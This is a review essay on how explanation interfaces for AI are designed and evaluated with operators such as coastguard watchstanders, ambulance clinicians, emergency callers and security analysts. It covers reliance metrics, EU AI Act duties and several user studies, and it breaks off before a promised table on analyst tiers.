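# Explanation interfaces for AI in security and emergency work: how users were involved and what the studies found

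## Explanation interfaces, their users, and how reliance is measured

An explanation interface is the part of a screen or dialogue that shows a person why an AI system gave its output. People want one because most current systems learn from large sets of examples, and even the builders often cannot say in plain terms why the system scored one case high and another low. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make such systems understandable. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) write that the field usually has an algorithm generate an explanation and an interface present it, a division they trace to DARPA, the American defence research agency. They add that developers often treat the presentation as secondary.

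In security and emergency work, the people who read these explanations do very different jobs. An emergency dispatcher decides what to send while the caller is still talking. A police officer may have a computed risk score for a victim of domestic violence. A coastguard watchstander, the person on duty in a rescue operations centre, chooses where to search for a drifting boat, and a firefighter may get a forecast of where the fire will be in twenty minutes. A security analyst works in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's computer networks for attacks, and spends much of the shift on alert triage, which means sorting incoming alerts into those that need action and those that do not. Anyone who uses email may see a banner warning that a message is phishing, a fraudulent attempt to get passwords or money. All of these people except the email user are operators,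 meaning that they act on an AI system's output at work. "End user" is a wider term that also includes the public.

These users have little time, and they can do harm by reacting too little or too much. A dispatcher who downgrades a cardiac arrest may lose the patient, but one who sends an ambulance to every chest pain can run out of ambulances. An analyst who escalates everything overloads her colleagues, and someone who obeys a false phishing warning may delete a real email from the hospital. Always following the machine when in doubt is therefore a bad rule, and so is always overriding it. Most of these users also have no training in machine learning. Security analysts come closest because they know computers, but even an analyst who knows exactly how a break-in unfolds may have no idea how a model arrived at a score.

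### One alert, four explanations

Suppose that at 03:12 someone fails 14 times in five minutes to log in to an employee's account, from an internet address new to the company's network. An AI system scores the resulting alert 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 and marks it as a probable attack. The analyst on the night shift has to decide whether to lock the account. If this is an attack and she waits, the attacker may get in. If it is an engineer abroad who has forgotten his password, locking the account will shut him out in the middle of a job.

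A feature importance explanation lists which inputs pushed the output up or down, and by how much. On her screen it might be a bar chart: failed logins +0.41, unknown address +0.28, time of night +0.09, no administrator rights on the account −0.12. Added to a baseline of 0.21, the system's average score, these give a total of 0.87. The bars add up exactly in SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. SHAP credits each input with the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. LIME, the main alternative, makes many slightly altered copies of the alert, has the model score each one, and fits a simple model to the scores near the original case. That simple model is a surrogate, an imitation of the original model that people can read. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it describes what the original model did,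 and researchers have to measure it separately.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. An example is "If the logins had come from an address this employee used in the past month, the system would have marked the alert as harmless." Usually there are many such changes (three attempts instead of 14 might also have changed the output), and Cappuccio and colleagues describe a method, DiCE, that generates several different ones at once. The bars and the counterfactual may be based on the same model and inputs, but the counterfactual suggests a check the analyst can make, namely whether the engineer is travelling.

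A written rationale puts the explanation into sentences, such as "Fourteen password attempts in five minutes from a new address fit the pattern of automated password guessing." A person can write it, a template can fill in the numbers, or a language model can compose all of it. It is probably the easiest of the four to read and also the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing. A template can name only the inputs its designer connected to it. A language model can produce a fluent reason that played no part in the score, and "automated password guessing" might be such a reason.

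A confidence display uses a number, bar or colour to show how sure the system is. In this example, it is a red bar at 87%. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, includes it among explanation methods but concedes that it does not directly explain how or why the model made its prediction. It is meant to help people decide whether to rely on the prediction. This works only if about 87 in 100 alerts with this score really are attacks, and such a match between scores and outcomes is not true of every model.

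None of the four contains the engineer's travel plans. The model never had that information, so no explanation of the model can supply it. A major reason to keep a human involved is that a person can find out such things.

### Two meanings of engagement

Researchers speak of "engaging" users in two largely unrelated senses. One is participatory design, in which future users help decide what developers build, through workshops, sketches and prototypes. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, surveyed 53 publications up to May 2022 and looked at when researchers involved users. In 84.9% of the publications (about 45), users helped evaluate a system. In 28.3% (about 15), researchers involved users at the start to find out who they were and what they needed. Only 17% (about 9) did both. Rates of user involvement across the field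 were probably lower, because the survey included only publications with at least one user study.

The other sense is whether the person thinks about the explanation before acting on it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites evidence that people must engage sufficiently with an explanation before they can use it to verify the AI's decision. Designers have tried to encourage this with cognitive forcing, an interface step, such as a delay or a requirement to answer first, that makes users think before they can accept advice.

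Either kind of engagement can occur without the other. Dispatchers might spend months helping to design a screen and like the result very much, but then click through it without looking. A five-second delay might make them look, even if none of them asked for it and they all resent it. When a study reports "high user engagement", readers therefore need to check which kind the researchers meant.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

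There is similar confusion about trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, the starting point for much of this literature, define trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, what the user does with the advice. They argue that trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since workload and time pressure also matter. They also argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, rather than simply more trust, because people who trust a system beyond its abilities misuse it and people who trust it too little leave a useful system unused. The match can be coarse or fine. For example, an analyst may have a fair idea of how good the alert system is on average without knowing that it does badly on logins from abroad.

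Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' trust scores correlated moderately with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation (r = .425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice (R² = .181). Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower trust, and one said they had checked out of distrust. If this holds more widely, designers who try to raise trust scores may be discouraging people from checking. However, the link is a correlation, and the effects were small.

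Reliance without trust may also be common in this line of work. For example, a dispatcher whose protocol requires her to follow the computed priority would rely on it whether or not she trusted it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice appropriately and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether they do.

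The target is calibrated reliance, which most papers call "appropriate reliance". It means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The standard applies case by case, because an overall rate of reliance can match the system's accuracy without improving the user's decisions. For example, if a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no alerts, an analyst who knows this might follow it 80 times and override it 20 times, but pick the 20 at random. On average, she would follow 64 right pieces of advice and override 4 wrong ones, so she would get 68 alerts right. She would get 80 right by accepting everything.

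### Two ratios, and an example with 100 alerts

The simplest way to measure reliance is to look only at final answers. Ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis do this, and count over-reliance when the AI and the user's final answer are both wrong. But the user may have reached the same wrong answer without the AI's advice, in which case the study counts agreement with the AI as reliance on it.

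Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed a way round this. The participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes, cases in which the two agree from the start give no clear signal of reliance, so only the disagreements count. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which come to this in words:

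$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly calibrated user scores 1 on both. A user who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a user who always ignores it scores the reverse.

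Suppose the night-shift analyst decides whether each of 100 alerts needs action. She and the AI agree from the start on 70, and she keeps her answer. On 20 she is wrong at first and the AI is right, and on 10 she is right at first and the AI is wrong. She judges one such set without explanations and a comparable set with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer (of 20) | 15 | 18 |
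| Keeps her right answer (of 10) | 4 | 2 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 20% |
| Switches in all | 21 | 26 |
| Right answers in the 30 disagreements | 19 | 20 |

With explanations, she switches to the AI's answer 26 times instead of 21, an increase of nearly a quarter, and gets 20 alerts right instead of 19. A vendor could truthfully report that explanations raised both acceptance and accuracy. But she would also have got 20 right by accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement. Her job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and with explanations she catches half as many.

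The gain of one right answer also depends on how often each kind of case occurs. The rise in relative AI reliance adds 20 × 0.15 = 3 right answers, and the fall in relative self-reliance removes 10 × 0.20 = 2. With a weaker system and 15 cases of each kind, the same change in her behaviour adds 2.25 and removes 3, a net loss of 0.75. Explanations that look helpful with a good model may therefore do harm with a worse one, or with the same model after attackers change their methods, even if she treats the advice exactly as before.

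The ratios also don't measure how serious a mistake is. Suppose the three extra right answers are harmless alerts that she would otherwise have escalated, and the two extra wrong ones are real break-ins that she had spotted but then dismissed on the AI's advice. Few security teams would accept two missed break-ins in exchange for three fewer false alarms.

The numbers above are invented, but a real experiment found a milder version of the pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that plain-language explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .515). These are shares of all trials with right or wrong advice, so they are similar but not identical to the two ratios. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose, which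 supported the paper's hypothesis. However, the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on agreement did not differ measurably between the two.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compared explanations that list features, explanations that show similar past cases, and a combination of both. It found no evidence that any of them improved any form of reliance over advice without explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and calls appropriate reliance through explanations "elusive", though it also mentions studies in which people with explanations did better than either the person or the AI alone. The example is therefore a reason to ask for both ratios whenever someone reports that users followed the advice more often, but it does not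 predict what an explanation will do.

However, this method requires a first answer from the user, whereas an analyst at work usually opens an alert with the score already on it. Asking for a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment may well make participants more careful than usual. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step procedure at least in part. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers (people paid by the task online), and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. These conditions differ from those in a control room.

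Some tasks do not fit the ratios. *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024) points out that when the answer is a number, switching to wrong advice can improve the answer if the advice is less wrong than the user's own guess. A watchstander who moves the search area from ten miles off to three miles off has followed wrong advice but brought the search closer to the people in the water.

### What European law requires

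The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes legal duties that address some of these questions. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities among them, or triage emergency patients. Statewatch's *Annex I* reprints this point together with the police entries.

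Point 6 covers several police uses: assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, polygraphs and similar tools, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending or reoffending, and profiling during an investigation. *Law Enforcement*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, explains that these uses are high-risk because there is a large imbalance of power and the outcome may be surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. Its example is a system that combines victim statements, police reports and restraining orders into a domestic-violence risk level. The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk label if they pose no significant risk, but the Service Desk says this one cannot be exempt because it profiles people. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also have sections on emergency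 calls and law enforcement.

Annex III has no entry for sorting security alerts or phishing warnings. Point 2 covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but recital 55 of the Act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. The night-shift analyst's tool is therefore most likely outside the high-risk rules, which do cover the dispatcher's tool.

For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, along with instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. Under the Act, the deployer is the organisation, such as a police force, not the officer at the screen. Article 14 is more relevant to the officer because it covers the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also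 be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine automatically or too much. Neither article prescribes a type of explanation or requires anyone to measure how often operators catch the system's errors. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but has no equivalent clause on under-reliance, though a dispatcher who ignores a correct warning can do as much harm as one who follows a wrong one.

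Under the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by a decision, such as suspects, have a right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Union or national law may make exceptions, and the right applies only where other Union law does not already provide it. A bar chart of feature weights that serves a trained operator tolerably well would hardly be a clear and meaningful explanation for a person affected by the decision.

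Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, does not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86, but it postpones the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities are behind schedule. The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, so the right in Article 86 formally took effect on the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But that right applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk, is also postponed. Whether anyone could enforce the right before December 2027 is debatable.

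A high-risk system already on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Police forces and many dispatch centres are public authorities, so some of their current tools could run until then without meeting Articles 13 and 14. Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of the staff who use their systems. It previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the same European Union amendment relaxed this duty and added that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

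## Designing explanations with operators: observation, workshops and prototypes

Operators who have never worked with an AI system that provides explanations may find it hard to say what explanations they would want. Participatory design gives them something concrete to react to, such as a wall of sticky notes, a comic strip in which the software fails, or a screen they can tap. Researchers have tried this with coastguard watchstanders, ambulance clinicians, emergency call-takers and people who had called 9-1-1, the American emergency number. Participants' answers depended a good deal on what the researchers showed them.

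### The Coast Guard project in Boston

*Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, worked with the watchstanders of the Coast Guard's Sector Boston. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the project and had already called for explainability in all the work of its science directorate. The team and the department still had to decide where in the command centre explainable AI would be useful, and they settled on search and rescue. The team then made a series of visits, writing a research plan before each one and new questions after it.

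On the first visit, the researchers mostly observed and asked questions. Coast Guard staff showed them SAROPS, a search-planning program that runs large numbers of randomised simulations. The team mapped a rescue from the first report of a missing person to the long paperwork at the end. No real case came in during the visit, so they watched the watchstanders handle a simulated one. They also interviewed the duty officer in charge and the people who track the situation at sea, coordinate the boats and aircraft, and listen to the radio. A simulated case can show who talks to whom and who enters which information, but it probably can't show which steps people skip in a real emergency.

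In the next session, called "SAR of the Future" (SAR stands for search and rescue), everyone, including the researchers, wrote down at least ten ideas for using AI or automation. The group sorted the ideas by topic, and each Coast Guard participant voted for the topic that interested them most and for the one they thought would matter most to the service. Some ideas were ambitious, such as software that recommends which boats to launch or a chatbot that answers questions about doctrine, but data entry won the vote. Watchstanders have to enter names, vessel details and phone numbers into a checklist, a case database and other systems, which is slow and tedious. A team that had arrived with a finished search-planning model to explain would probably never have learned that data entry was the priority.

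On later visits, participants proposed specific data-entry tasks to automate. For each task, they wrote down what data it would need, how someone could check the result, and what accuracy, legal or ethical worries they had. Asking how they would check a result is a good way to learn what explanations watchstanders need, because they can answer from experience instead of having to imagine software they have never seen.

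The researchers welcomed ideas that needed no AI, but shortlisted only those that required it, that they could build and test, and that they expected to have a high impact. The laboratory therefore chose which ideas to pursue within the area the watchstanders had picked. A simple link between two databases would copy a phone number across without AI, and would need no explanation. The paper does not discuss whether such a link would have solved much of the problem.

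The team wrote three scenarios from the shortlist. In the first, the AI writes the narrative and timeline of a case. In the second, it analyses an incoming call and suggests questions to ask. In the third, it fills in details of the vessel and what happened to the property. The watchstanders worked in three groups and drew two storyboards of each scenario, one with the AI doing the task well and one with the AI doing it badly.

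The laboratory turned these drawings into clickable prototypes with Axure, a program for mocking up screens. One screen is for a watchstander answering a distress call by radio. It offers follow-up questions and suggested answers, which she can accept or correct, and shows whether each answer came from the call audio or from another source, such as the vessel database. It also underlines words that the speech recognition software transcribed with low confidence, such as "no, ours" in the example, where the caller had said "no oars". Another screen shows a generated summary, "35FT F/V NO OARS", with the transcript passages that led to it highlighted in blue.

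The watchstanders liked the prototypes. One praised the option of going straight to the source in the transcript and the label "suggested" on the answers, adding, "It gives me confidence that I can verify the options." They also asked the team to remove the running transcript from the screen during incoming calls because it could distract and bias them. During a call, the watchstander's best source is the caller's voice, and a transcript error such as "no, ours" could make her mishear it too. When she writes up the case an hour later, she needs the transcript to check the summary.

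Unlike bars of feature weights, links to the source let the watchstander check whether the summary is true without needing to know how the model works. But in a mock-up the designers choose which passages to highlight. Working software would have to find them itself, and it might highlight a plausible passage that had little to do with the sentence it generated. The team built no working software and left testing the explanations in a functional prototype to future work. They also did not report how many watchstanders took part. The watchstander's remark shows that she felt able to verify the suggestions, but it is unknown how often she would do so at the end of a night shift.

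### An ambulance prototype from Gothenburg

A Swedish project had clinicians work through patient cases on a prototype. *Design for Integrating Explainable AI for Dynamic Risk Prediction in Ambulance IT-systems* (Wallsten and Axton, 2023), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes the design process at length. *Design for Integrating Explainable AI for Dynamic Risk Prediction* (Wallstén, Axton and colleagues, 2023) reports it more briefly, together with the test. The project built on work by Andersson and Maxstad (2022), who used interviews, on-site observation and a focus group of ambulance nurses to prepare for AI decision support.

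The underlying model estimates how severely a patient is injured. Its developer had found that neural networks and simpler methods performed about equally well, so the designers started from logistic regression. This method multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which makes it easy to see how much each input contributed. Wallstén and colleagues write that their design would not currently be possible with a neural network. That seems too strong, since SHAP or LIME could also rank a neural network's inputs, although someone would then have to check how accurately the ranking reflects the network.

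The interface is an overlay that the clinician can open at any time by swiping on the crew's tablet. The top section shows the predicted triage colour, the model's confidence on a five-step scale and a box for treatment guidelines. Below it are two rows of cards, with the most influential inputs on the left. One row shows inputs that point towards a serious condition, such as high age, and the other shows inputs that count against one, such as normal brain function. The clinician can switch the cards to a bar chart. The bottom section lists the missing measurements that would most increase the model's confidence, with fields for entering them.

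Seven ambulance clinicians aged 25 to 48 tried it. A short video asked them to imagine using, for the first time, an AI application that had passed clinical testing and certification. They then handled two invented patients. One had been in a car crash, a common kind of case that crews rate too high. The other was an 80-year-old woman who had fallen on a hard floor, a kind of case that crews rate too low. The clinicians entered the data as their normal protocol requires, said aloud what they were thinking (the think-aloud protocol), and were interviewed afterwards.

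When the notification of a prediction appeared, most participants finished the page they were on before opening the overlay. They understood the prediction, but some could not tell the two rows of cards apart until the researchers gave them hints. On a real call nobody would give hints, and a clinician who mixed up the rows would think the model had counted a reassuring sign as an alarming one, even though the explanation was accurate.

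A few times, clinicians trusted the model less because they felt it used too few inputs. But Wallstén and colleagues cite an earlier study of a related model, which found that five to seven inputs can be enough for high accuracy. An accurate explanation may therefore have lowered trust in a sound model. The paper suggests teaching nurses why the model doesn't need more inputs, which seems better than adding inputs to the screen that hardly matter.

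All the clinicians appreciated the cards and the list of missing measurements, because these could remind them of something they had forgotten to measure or had underrated. This benefit may owe little to the AI, since a good paper checklist might remind them of the same things, and the test didn't include one for comparison. But a list tailored to the patient is shorter than a general checklist, so people in a hurry are more likely to read it.

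The clinicians also agreed that they needed the explanation features to trust the system. They felt more confident when the prediction matched their own view, and reconsidered what they might have missed when it differed. When they were unsure whether to choose orange or yellow, the prediction could sway them, much as a colleague's opinion would. Wallstén and colleagues infer that the disagreements probably reduce bias. The clinicians' comments make this plausible, but they also show how the system could contribute to mistakes. If a clinician and the model both rate the 80-year-old woman too low, their agreement makes the clinician more confident in the wrong rating. A wrong prediction can also sway a clinician who is unsure. Wallstén and colleagues warn of over-reliance, but they mention no test case built around an error by the AI, and people who have just heard that an application is certified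 have little reason to look for errors.

### Emergency calls, from both ends of the line

In *Supporting Callers’ Needs in Crisis*, Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 253 people who had called 9-1-1 about a medical emergency, interviewed 12 callers, and held five workshops of about two hours with 12 participants in total. A few people took part in more than one stage. No call-takers took part, so the results concern what the public wants from an emergency service that uses AI and offer little evidence of what call-takers need.

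In the workshops, participants first described their own calls. They then critiqued storyboards of four ideas: video calling, location sharing, live translation and ambulance tracking. For this they used a scheme called "Rose, Thorn, Bud", in which a rose is a strength, a thorn is a problem and a bud is something to develop. Finally, they sketched their own designs, first alone and then as a group.

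The clearest request for a way to check the AI concerned translation. Nearly everyone worried about accuracy, especially with medical terms, slang and dialects. One design shows the caller's words on the screen next to the translation, so that people can spot mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a caller who speaks a Chinese dialect and can see at once whether the characters match what she said. This lets her check whether the software transcribed her correctly, but she can't check the translation if she doesn't read English. The call-taker can read the English but not the Chinese, so a translation error could get past both of them. Catching it would take a further step, such as translating the English back into Chinese for her to confirm.

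Participants also liked the idea of AI that groups calls about the same accident and puts the most urgent first, as long as a trained call-taker checks the result. One pointed out that a machine may miss context, as with a caller "who sounds calm but is actually having a heart attack." Others asked who would be responsible for a mistake. The participants wanted a human who could overrule the system, and a better explanation of the score would not satisfy them.

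Callers most wanted to know whether an ambulance was on its way and how long it would take, which they could not tell after hanging up. All 12 workshop participants rated ambulance tracking as very useful, and 77 of the 253 survey respondents (30%, though the paper reports 20.2%) wanted to see the arrival time. Zhang and colleagues call the present system a "black box", a term AI researchers normally use for models whose workings nobody can follow. Here it describes the dispatch procedure, which callers could follow on a map showing the ambulance's movements.

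In Germany, people report medical emergencies and fires to a control centre by calling 112. *Towards a Case-Based Support for Responding Emergency Calls* (2024) describes the conversation that follows as a repeating cycle between caller and call-taker. Anything new on the screen competes with that conversation for the call-taker's limited attention. Maletzki, Elsenbast and Reuter-Oppermann (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Interaction in Medical Emergency Call Handling*, therefore ask which interfaces and mechanisms would let call-takers work with an AI system without using up mental capacity that is often already strained. They combined published guidelines for human-AI interaction with workshops with domain experts. Such guidelines are general and mostly come from calmer settings, so it is important that experts say which ones a call-taker could follow during a call.

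Call-takers also know things that a model may not. In *Designing for Control in Nurse-AI Collaboration During Emergency Medical Calls*, Berge, Guribye and colleagues (2023) worked with nurses who judge by telephone how urgently a patient needs help. AI symptom checkers are taking over some of this work, and Berge and colleagues object that these tools exclude several vulnerable groups of patients and leave out nurses' skill in talking with callers. An explanation that lists only the recorded symptoms would leave out this skill too. As the title indicates, their design question was how much control the nurse has over the AI, a concern close to that of the callers who wanted a person to make the final decision.

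The callers' sketch showed live text on the screen, which is almost exactly what the Boston watchstanders asked to have removed. Both groups may be right. A caller who shares no language with the call-taker has no better option than the text, but for a watchstander who understands the caller, it is just more to read. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about ambulance services, where the work passes through distinct stages, each with its own information needs, constraints and forms of collaboration. If a designer asks whether users want a transcript without specifying which users and when, the answer will be wrong for some of them.

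### What each method brings out

Observation is a good way to find habits that nobody thinks to mention. Wallsten and Axton followed an ambulance crew in the Halland region through a full shift, from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., and visited the main ambulance station in Gothenburg, where crews still kept their records on paper. They saw that clinicians enter most of their data after they have triaged the patient. Few clinicians would have mentioned this if asked which explanation they preferred, yet it would make an AI adviser nearly useless, because the adviser would lack the data it needs until after the decision. This is why the prototype puts so much emphasis on quick data entry and the list of missing measurements.

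Interviews with experts show what they believe a good system should have, which can conflict with what designers observe. One of the five experts in the Chalmers project, an industry veteran who had helped to develop a widely used ambulance system, wanted crews to be able to "drill down" from a recommendation to its causes and sources. The designers sketched this feature, but they had seen how briefly crews touch a screen during a call, and a nurse they consulted confirmed that hardly anyone would use it during triage. They were also short of time, so they dropped it from the triage screen and imagined it on the summary page, where nurses would have time to read. Wallstén and colleagues still list it as an idea for future versions, which is reasonable because clinicians have different needs when reviewing a case afterwards than at the roadside.

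Workshop votes show participants' priorities only among the options offered. Participants in Boston wrote the options themselves, while the researchers in the 9-1-1 workshops brought four, drawn from earlier interviews, the survey and published research. Zhang and colleagues report that 7 of 12 workshop participants proposed AI translation, but the storyboards already included it, so this is weaker evidence of demand than the 5 of 12 interviewees who proposed it. The survey also included few people from the group for whom a translation error would be most dangerous. Of its 253 respondents, 222 spoke English very fluently and two described themselves as not too fluent or not fluent at all.

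Storyboarding an AI's failures as well as its successes gets people to talk about consequences, such as who will take the blame. The Boston watchstanders worried about callers' privacy, the safety of AI in life-or-death situations, liability if it failed, and the extra time they would spend correcting what it wrote. The paper attributes these worries to the interviews, idea sessions and storyboards together, so it is unclear how many came from the drawings of failure. Even so, the exercise prompts such concerns directly and needs only a sheet of paper.

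Correcting the software's errors can take more time than the software saves. Suppose a watchstander needs ten minutes to fill in a case by hand, three minutes to check one the software has filled in, and fourteen more to repair it if it is faulty. On average, the software then saves time only if fewer than half of the cases are faulty. If she skips the check, she saves ten minutes per case, but the errors stay in the record. A manager who judges the system by minutes saved will therefore see the best results from people who never look at the explanation.

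Think-aloud tests catch misreadings that no one would report in a workshop, because people don't know they have misread something. Before the test, the designers had shown the Chalmers prototype to experts at meetings and in recorded videos, and the feedback was largely about presentation, such as whether to use cards or a chart. The two rows of cards look clear to the person who drew them, but clinicians confused the rows when they had to use the screen.

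A few people are enough to find such flaws, which supports the proposal by Maletzki and colleagues to run small evaluations of single use cases early in design and leave the full evaluation for later. Testing whether decisions improve takes far more. If clinicians triaged 60% of patients correctly without the interface and 75% with it, a large improvement, researchers would need about 150 decisions with the interface and 150 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if the same few clinicians made many of the decisions. In the Chalmers test, seven clinicians handled two patients each, and all 14 cases used the interface. Wallstén and colleagues call for a large study that compares final triage decisions with the AI's. Until someone runs one, their clinicians' belief that the explanations make patients safer remains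 an informed opinion, as does the Boston watchstanders' enthusiasm.

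## Surveys and interviews: what operators say they want explained

Surveys and interviews can reach staff from many workplaces without researchers having to build anything first, whereas workshops and prototype tests usually involve about a dozen people, often from one organisation. Staff in security centres, police forces and rescue teams gave many of the same answers. They want evidence they can check, facts about their own organisation or incident, and short text when they are in a hurry. They differ over how much they want to know about the model itself, and it is doubtful how well any of these wishes predict what they do with an alert.

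### Who answered, and what researchers showed them

The largest study began with a survey, which Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) reported in *Survey Perspective*, a short paper for an information-retrieval symposium. The team's longer manuscript, *Too Much to Trust?*, reports 248 survey respondents and adds interviews with 24 analysts. It uses the layout of the October 2025 ACM CCS security conference but lists its authors as "Anonymous", as papers do during review, so it is best treated as a preprint.

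The survey took 15 to 20 minutes and included screenshots of two mock dashboards with confidence scores, attack timelines and lists of influential features. The short paper reports 236 responses, including some that people had submitted but generative AI had written. Graduate researchers kept only the responses they judged to be written by humans, but the paper does not say how many remained. The longer manuscript describes the survey without mentioning this problem. Neither paper gives percentages for the preferences it reports, so the interviews are more useful.

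Those interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes each. The manuscript gives their total length as over 810 minutes in one place and 761 in another, an average of 34 or 32 minutes. That is short for an interview meant to cover a person's job and tools, a dashboard and sample explanations.

Two earlier studies had fewer participants. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners, from front-line analysts to senior managers, for about an hour each. They described four kinds of explanation, using examples such as a suspicious file: the features that mattered most, a confidence score, similar known files, and the file's history in past attacks.

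Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people from a single security operations centre about two alerts for a network scan, in which an intruder probes machines for a way in. One alert came from a hand-written rule that fires when an address sends more than 50 probing packets in a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw this alert first without an explanation, then with the three features that LIME and SHAP each ranked as most important.

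### Evidence about the event, and reasons for the score

Mink and colleagues found that practitioners wanted explanations for two purposes. One was to check whether the model was working correctly, and highlighted features helped with that. The other was to understand what was happening on the network and decide what to do next. Existing methods helped less with this, and participants wanted the system to connect an event to earlier ones and let them ask follow-up questions.

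The other two studies give more detail on this second purpose. A manager interviewed by Rastogi and colleagues wanted to know which logs or past incidents a figure such as 92% confidence was based on. Another participant complained that a popular detection product had no information about the organisation it was protecting. The staff who spoke to Eriksson and Grov asked which traffic was internal, where the sensor was in the network, how often the same rule or model had been right before, and what colleagues had concluded about earlier alerts of the same type.

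Much of what operators say they want explained is context about the event rather than the model's reasoning. For example, an analyst can look up whether a user has ever opened a file at night, and the answer helps her judge the alert whether or not the model used it. But if the model never had that information, the screen should not present it as the reason for the score. An interface could show what drove the score in one panel and what the organisation knows in another, though none of the three studies tested such a layout.

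Analysts also wanted the system to combine separate alerts into a narrative of one attack, which they currently do themselves. Rastogi and colleagues propose that the software write this narrative, but their own example contains two errors. The example log has three lines: a failed password attempt on an administrator's account, a switch by that account to full system rights, and an outgoing connection. The proposed narrative opens with "brute-force access", though the log shows only one failed attempt and no successful login. It then labels the sequence as an attack through the Windows command shell, although the commands belong to Unix-type systems. An analyst could catch both errors by reading the log, but the narrative was meant to save her that work.

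Hand-written rules can need explanation even though people can read them. Staff in the study by Eriksson and Grov found the rule-based alert easy to understand, but the researchers had given them the rule, it was simple, and most of them were used to such alerts. Participants told Mink and colleagues that rules can be hard to interpret when they are complex or when someone else wrote them. A security team with thousands of inherited rules may therefore struggle to interpret its alerts much as a team using a neural network does.

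Many analysts wanted to understand the model as a whole, in more depth than SHAP and LIME allowed, although Eriksson and Grov had expected them to want the machine learning hidden. Participants also valued seeing features they had previously considered uninteresting. One said that the two methods showed values "I never would have thought of checking" and that this sped up the work. The group as a whole saw no advantage in analysis time, but nobody timed them. An unfamiliar feature may be a real clue or a quirk of the training data. A table of three features can't show which, which may be why people who found the table interesting went on to ask about the model.

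### Short answers for some, model internals for others

Analysts in the newer interviews were less interested in the model, at least while sorting alerts. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one told Rastogi and colleagues, and asked for straightforward next steps instead. Participants rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts or uncertainty figures in real time. Yet confidence scores and feature contributions were among the most valued items in the team's survey, and respondents preferred charts to long text. The results may differ because the survey asked which dashboard features people valued, while the interviews asked them to talk through their work, and people can value a chart without using it on a shift.

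Most security centres divide their analysts into three tiers, and Rastogi and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to this division. The table lists what each tier said it wanted and the screen the team proposes for it, using the example of a phishing email sent to a finance department.

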